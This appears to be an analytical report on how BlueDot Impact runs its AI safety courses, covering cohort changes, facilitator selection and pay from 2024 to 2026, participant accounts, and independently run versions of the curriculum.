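At the end of the learning phase in March, BlueDot moved participants into new cohorts, hoping that people with similar projects could help each other. Attendance dropped from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session. Several facilitators called the reshuffle a mistake. One wrote that the original cohorts had formed a bond, and that the project cohorts were "much less engaged and had a much higher attrition rate". Jones agreed, adding that the reshuffle had confused people and made extra work for staff.

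BlueDot first tried keeping cohorts together in its April 2024 governance course. It seems to have decided this late, because it still promised on its page for that round, *AI Governance Course*, to introduce participants to people working on similar projects. Jones wrote that an initial analysis suggested more people were carrying on into the project phase, but gave no figures. The index of BlueDot Impact's *Blog* up to October 2024 lists no retrospective of the governance round. According to the June interviews, governance participants had asked for less time in pairs and more group discussion, while alignment participants had not, even though both courses used pairs about equally often.

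Keeping cohorts together did not stop them from shrinking. When BlueDot disbanded the smallest ones in June, their members had to join new groups or change their meeting time, the same kind of disruption BlueDot had just tried to end. After the complaints about short notice, Jones listed merging and disbanding cohorts more smoothly among the main things to improve.

One facilitator in the March round complained that it was hard to pick out the important messages in the facilitators' Slack channel. Jones recorded the complaint but proposed no remedy. Reducing the traffic would have been difficult, because BlueDot collected suggestions for the session plans in that channel, and participants appreciated facilitators who answered questions on Slack.

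Facilitators in March also thought BlueDot's suggested project ideas were too ambitious for newcomers. Projects overran, which may have discouraged some participants. BlueDot responded with the templates and examples, but in June a facilitator and some participants still found the suggested 20 hours too short and said several of the listed ideas would take a beginner longer. Even so, half of the participants submitted something.

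Some June facilitators had a more basic objection, that the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed the second session, which BlueDot planned to rework for October.

### Spotting promising participants

At the end of a round, BlueDot asked facilitators to name participants who seemed especially promising. It counted these people as strong participants, along with anyone who had received the top rating as an applicant or submitted a high-quality project.

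In March, facilitators recommended 11% of the participants with the top application rating and 5% of the others. Jones reported a p-value of 0.04, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the rating and the recommendations were unrelated. The two groups did about the same on the other two measures. In the top-rated group, 14% produced high-quality projects and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 12% and 30% of the others. With three comparisons, one p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence that the rating is related to how participants do on the course.

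If the link is real, facilitators may have seen the same motivation that staff saw in the applications. Jones thought top-rated participants were often keener to work in AI safety but also busier, which would explain why their projects and attendance did not stand out. Staff and facilitators may also both have been impressed by people who express themselves well.

Facilitators differed a fair amount in whom they recommended, so a participant's chances probably depended partly on who led their cohort. BlueDot also considered experience when forming cohorts. A few generous facilitators with strong groups could therefore have produced part of the gap.

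## The $250 session fee and the expert facilitator, 2025 to 2026

By April 2026, spotting promising participants was a core part of the facilitator's job. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, an advert online that month, required candidates to be talent scouts with "good taste" who could help participants into opportunities after the course. They also had to know the subject well beyond the curriculum and lead discussions by asking questions. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitate our courses* listed the same requirements in December.

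BlueDot now runs four courses with facilitators. Most people start with AGI Strategy, and the others are Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, which covers pandemics. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. AGI Strategy takes five weeks, or five days at five hours a day. In both *AGI Strategy* and *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion. BlueDot also offers a project course with mentors, and The Future of AI, a two-hour introduction that people take alone.

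### Who qualifies

BlueDot now rules out anyone with "no direct experience in AI safety/governance". In 2024, such experience was only a bonus, and a machine learning engineer who had read the whole syllabus could have qualified without it.

BlueDot also looks for signs of standing in the field, such as public writing, work at a relevant organisation, or being asked by others for recommendations. It wants facilitators who have mastered the Socratic method of drawing out ideas with questions, and who can challenge participants who may become leaders themselves. It does not want people who prefer lecturing, or who see the work as "just facilitation" or an easy side income.

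Candidates apply through a form, and people who have already facilitated a course can use a quicker one. BlueDot does not explain how it tests for Socratic skill or mention a practice session like the one for Teaching Fellows.

BlueDot has three kinds of candidate in mind. Adjuncts teach to increase the impact they already have, fellow-researchers teach to complement their own research, and dedicated educators make teaching their career. Adjuncts and fellow-researchers would introduce participants to more working specialists, but they have little free time, so BlueDot probably still needs dedicated educators who each lead many cohorts.

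The stricter requirements also mean that participants take longer to become facilitators. Reynolds went from participant to paid facilitator in about a year, but someone new to the field now needs relevant experience from elsewhere first. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan described having a non-technical background working with people and wanting to do more facilitation in AI safety. Dillan applied to take the course and also set up a reading group on its curriculum, which is one way to practice facilitating without BlueDot's approval.

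### What a cohort pays

BlueDot pays $250 a session for about three hours of preparation and two of discussion, or about $50 an hour. A facilitator with one cohort earns $1,250 for the five sessions of AGI Strategy and $1,500 for the six of Technical AI Safety or Biosecurity. In 2024 BlueDot paid £80 for the same five hours of work. The new fee is more than double that at any recent exchange rate. But BlueDot no longer lists paid training units, which had added £240.

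Each further cohort pays $150 a session, because the facilitator has already done much of the preparation:

| Cohorts | Five-session course | Six-session course | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,250 | $1,500 | $250 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $200 |
| 5 | $4,250 | $5,100 | $170 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $9,600 | $160 |

At $50 an hour, the $150 session fee for an extra cohort covers the two-hour discussion and one more hour for work such as reading that cohort's exercise responses. A facilitator who needs only half an hour for that work earns $60 an hour on the extra cohort, and one who needs two hours earns $37.50. In 2024 BlueDot paid the same for every cohort, so fellows who saved time by reusing their preparation kept the whole benefit. Now most of the benefit goes to BlueDot, which pays about $156 per participant when a facilitator leads one five-session cohort of eight, and $100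 when a facilitator leads ten such cohorts. Leading many cohorts still raises a facilitator's income, but it no longer raises the hourly rate much.

A dedicated educator who led two cohorts of the five-day version of AGI Strategy would work a 40-hour week and earn $2,000. Forty-eight such weeks would bring in $96,000, which is within the $80,000 to $120,000 that BlueDot Impact offered for a junior post in San Francisco around the start of 2026. But that post also came with a pension contribution and private healthcare, while facilitators have no guarantee of work, and BlueDot still adjusts their pay when it disbands a cohort.

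Some facilitators have also received research grants. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 small grants, mostly to participants and facilitators doing technical AI safety research. The average grant was about $650, and most paid for computing power or access to AI models. For a fellow-researcher, the average grant is worth roughly half the fee for a cohort.

### Paid calls and project mentors

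In April 2026, BlueDot offered facilitators $250, the value of one session, for one-to-one mentoring, without specifying how many calls that covered. By December it was paying $50 for each call with a standout participant, up to four per cohort. Four calls raised the pay for a five-session cohort from $1,250 to $1,450. Teaching Fellows had earned nothing extra for such calls.

The $50 covers preparation, the call, any introductions afterwards and a short report, so a facilitator must finish all of this in an hour to match the hourly rate for sessions. BlueDot considers the calls among the most valuable things facilitators do, because it learns about exceptional people through them.

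In a cohort of eight, the facilitator can be paid for calls with up to four participants and has to judge which ones stand out. The fee per call gives the facilitator a small incentive to judge generously. The greater risk is probably that a quiet participant gets no call and so misses the introductions.

BlueDot has also separated project work from the main courses. Participants who want to do a technical project now apply for the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a 30-hour course with its own mentors. According to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*, these mentors earn $250 a session, or $1,000 for the four sessions.

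Mentors spend one hour a week with the whole group and four hours helping individuals. In a group of eight, each person would get half an hour, compared with the roughly ten minutes a Teaching Fellow could spare in 2024. BlueDot lists no lower rate for a second group, presumably because individual help cannot be reused. It requires mentors to have published several of their own AI safety projects and mentored people before.

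A mentor's goal is for everyone in the group to publish a project by the end of the sprint. Mentors advise on what is worth working on, which tools to use and whom to talk to, and they are supposed to contact participants without waiting to be asked. The goal gives mentors a reason to steer beginners towards projects they can finish, which may help with the overambitious projects that facilitators complained about in 2024. However, it sets no standard for quality, so a mentor could meet it with four weeks of modest write-ups.

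### How many experts the courses need

BlueDot Impact had trained over 7,000 people by April 2026, and by December it reported a total of 12,000. If the two figures are comparable, it trained about 5,000 people in eight months, enough to fill 500 to 830 cohorts at six to ten participants each.

The fees would come to between $625,000 and $1.04 million if each facilitator led one five-session cohort, or between $425,000 and $710,000 if each led five such cohorts. Six-session courses cost a fifth more, and one-to-one calls are extra. BlueDot has raised $73.5 million, so it can easily afford these sums.

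Finding enough facilitators is harder. At that pace, BlueDot starts 60 to 100 cohorts a month. In BlueDot Impact's October 2026 podcast interview with Erwan, the number of people working full-time on making AI go well was estimated at two to three thousand. If each facilitator led one cohort, BlueDot would need 2% to 5% of those people each month. The true share is lower because biosecurity cohorts can draw on another field and some facilitators work on AI safety only part-time. Even so, it is high enough that BlueDot can't rely on adjuncts who lead only one cohort each.

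BlueDot Impact had grown more slowly before 2026. According to the yearly figures on its *About us* page, it had trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024. It can therefore have trained little more than 2,000 in the 15 months before April 2026, well short of the 5,000 it had forecast for 2025 alone. BlueDot has not published an explanation, and a shortage of facilitators is only one possible cause.

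BlueDot's most ambitious target needed no facilitators, because it was for The Future of AI, a course people take by themselves. According to *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a July 2025 job description on the recruitment site PCDN, BlueDot planned to train about 100,000 people a year through the course by 2027. Teaching that many people in cohorts of eight would take 12,500 cohorts a year.

### Accounts from facilitators and participants

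The most detailed account by a facilitator from this period is Chris Strahle's *How I facilitate* (August 2026), published on BlueDot's blog as advice for new facilitators. Strahle writes as a member of BlueDot, so the account is not independent. In a sample message to a biosecurity cohort, Strahle mentions having worked as a medical doctor and management consultant and now moving back into biosecurity. BlueDot's experts evidently include people who are changing careers themselves.

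Strahle's routine shows how a facilitator can spend three hours preparing. Strahle reads the session plan, then the texts, adding quotations and questions to the cohort's shared document. Strahle also writes out answers to the exercises, because it is easier to challenge a participant's answer when there is a worked one to compare it with. Two days before the session, participants get a reminder and a request to name the topic they are preparing, so that they don't all choose the same one.

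Strahle asks participants who come unprepared to move to another session. They used to sit in silently, but this disrupted the session and they often came unprepared again. When someone talks for more than a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand to give them about 30 seconds to finish. If they carry on, Strahle sums up their point and passes to the next person. Strahle explains these rules in the first session, and finds that people accept them when they know the purpose is to help them learn.

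Participants who wrote about the 2026 courses said more about the material than about the facilitators. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer recommended the course and said they had changed what they were working on because of the unit on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

*Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by a Nigerian microbiologist, is more critical. The author liked the push towards practical projects but thought that discussions of AGI strategy often assumed strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. The author said that someone who only read the curriculum would miss the exchange of ideas and experience. But the author also felt that the community was "biased towards some kind of people and location", and had found nobody in biosecurity interested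 in their project idea. A well-connected facilitator is supposed to help participants find such people, though one account cannot show how often this fails to happen.

### Groups that run the course themselves

Anyone can run a version of BlueDot Impact's courses without asking permission. Independent groups may use its exercises, discussion documents, session plans and facilitator training materials, but BlueDot does not train their facilitators. The groups must credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves, so a student society may not advertise "the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course".

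In the Effective Altruism Forum version of this guidance, BlueDot Impact also offers to pay local organisers its normal facilitator rate to lead an official cohort. The organiser must have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply, and participants must pass BlueDot's usual selection. BlueDot's own blog version omits this option, so BlueDot may have withdrawn the offer.

The independent groups vary widely. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, beginning in November 2026, offered 10 to 12 places with one facilitator and met in person for three hours a week, an hour longer than BlueDot's sessions. Its *Frontier AI Governance course*, which covered the governance curriculum, had two facilitators for 12 people. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an eight-week course for around nine people in Christchurch, New Zealand, which took its organiser about 150 hours. Leading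 eight sessions at five hours each would take 40 hours, so most of the work was probably organising.

AI Safety Collab (2025) takes over some of that work by giving local groups templates, facilitator training and help with marketing. It reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had completed the course. The organiser Gergo (2025) wrote in *Why not just send people to BlueDot* that volunteers had run the scheme for about 400 people at the cost of a Zoom subscription. Gergo argued that local groups were worth starting despite BlueDot's existence, partly because BlueDot had accepted only 28% of applicants to its alignment course. Erwan agreed with much of this in the comments and said that a rival would push BlueDot to improve.

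Using volunteers saves organisers money, but the facilitators work unpaid. AI Safety Cape Town ran a pilot AISF course with 18 volunteer facilitators, and 76 participants finished it. Afterwards Hyams, in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $3,960. Each facilitator would have received $220 for the whole course, less than BlueDot now pays for one session. The appeal raised nothing. Donors gave no reasons, but the course was already over, so their money would have rewarded the volunteers without producing any more teaching. BlueDot now invites independent groups with especially talented members to apply for a grant, which can include a stipend.
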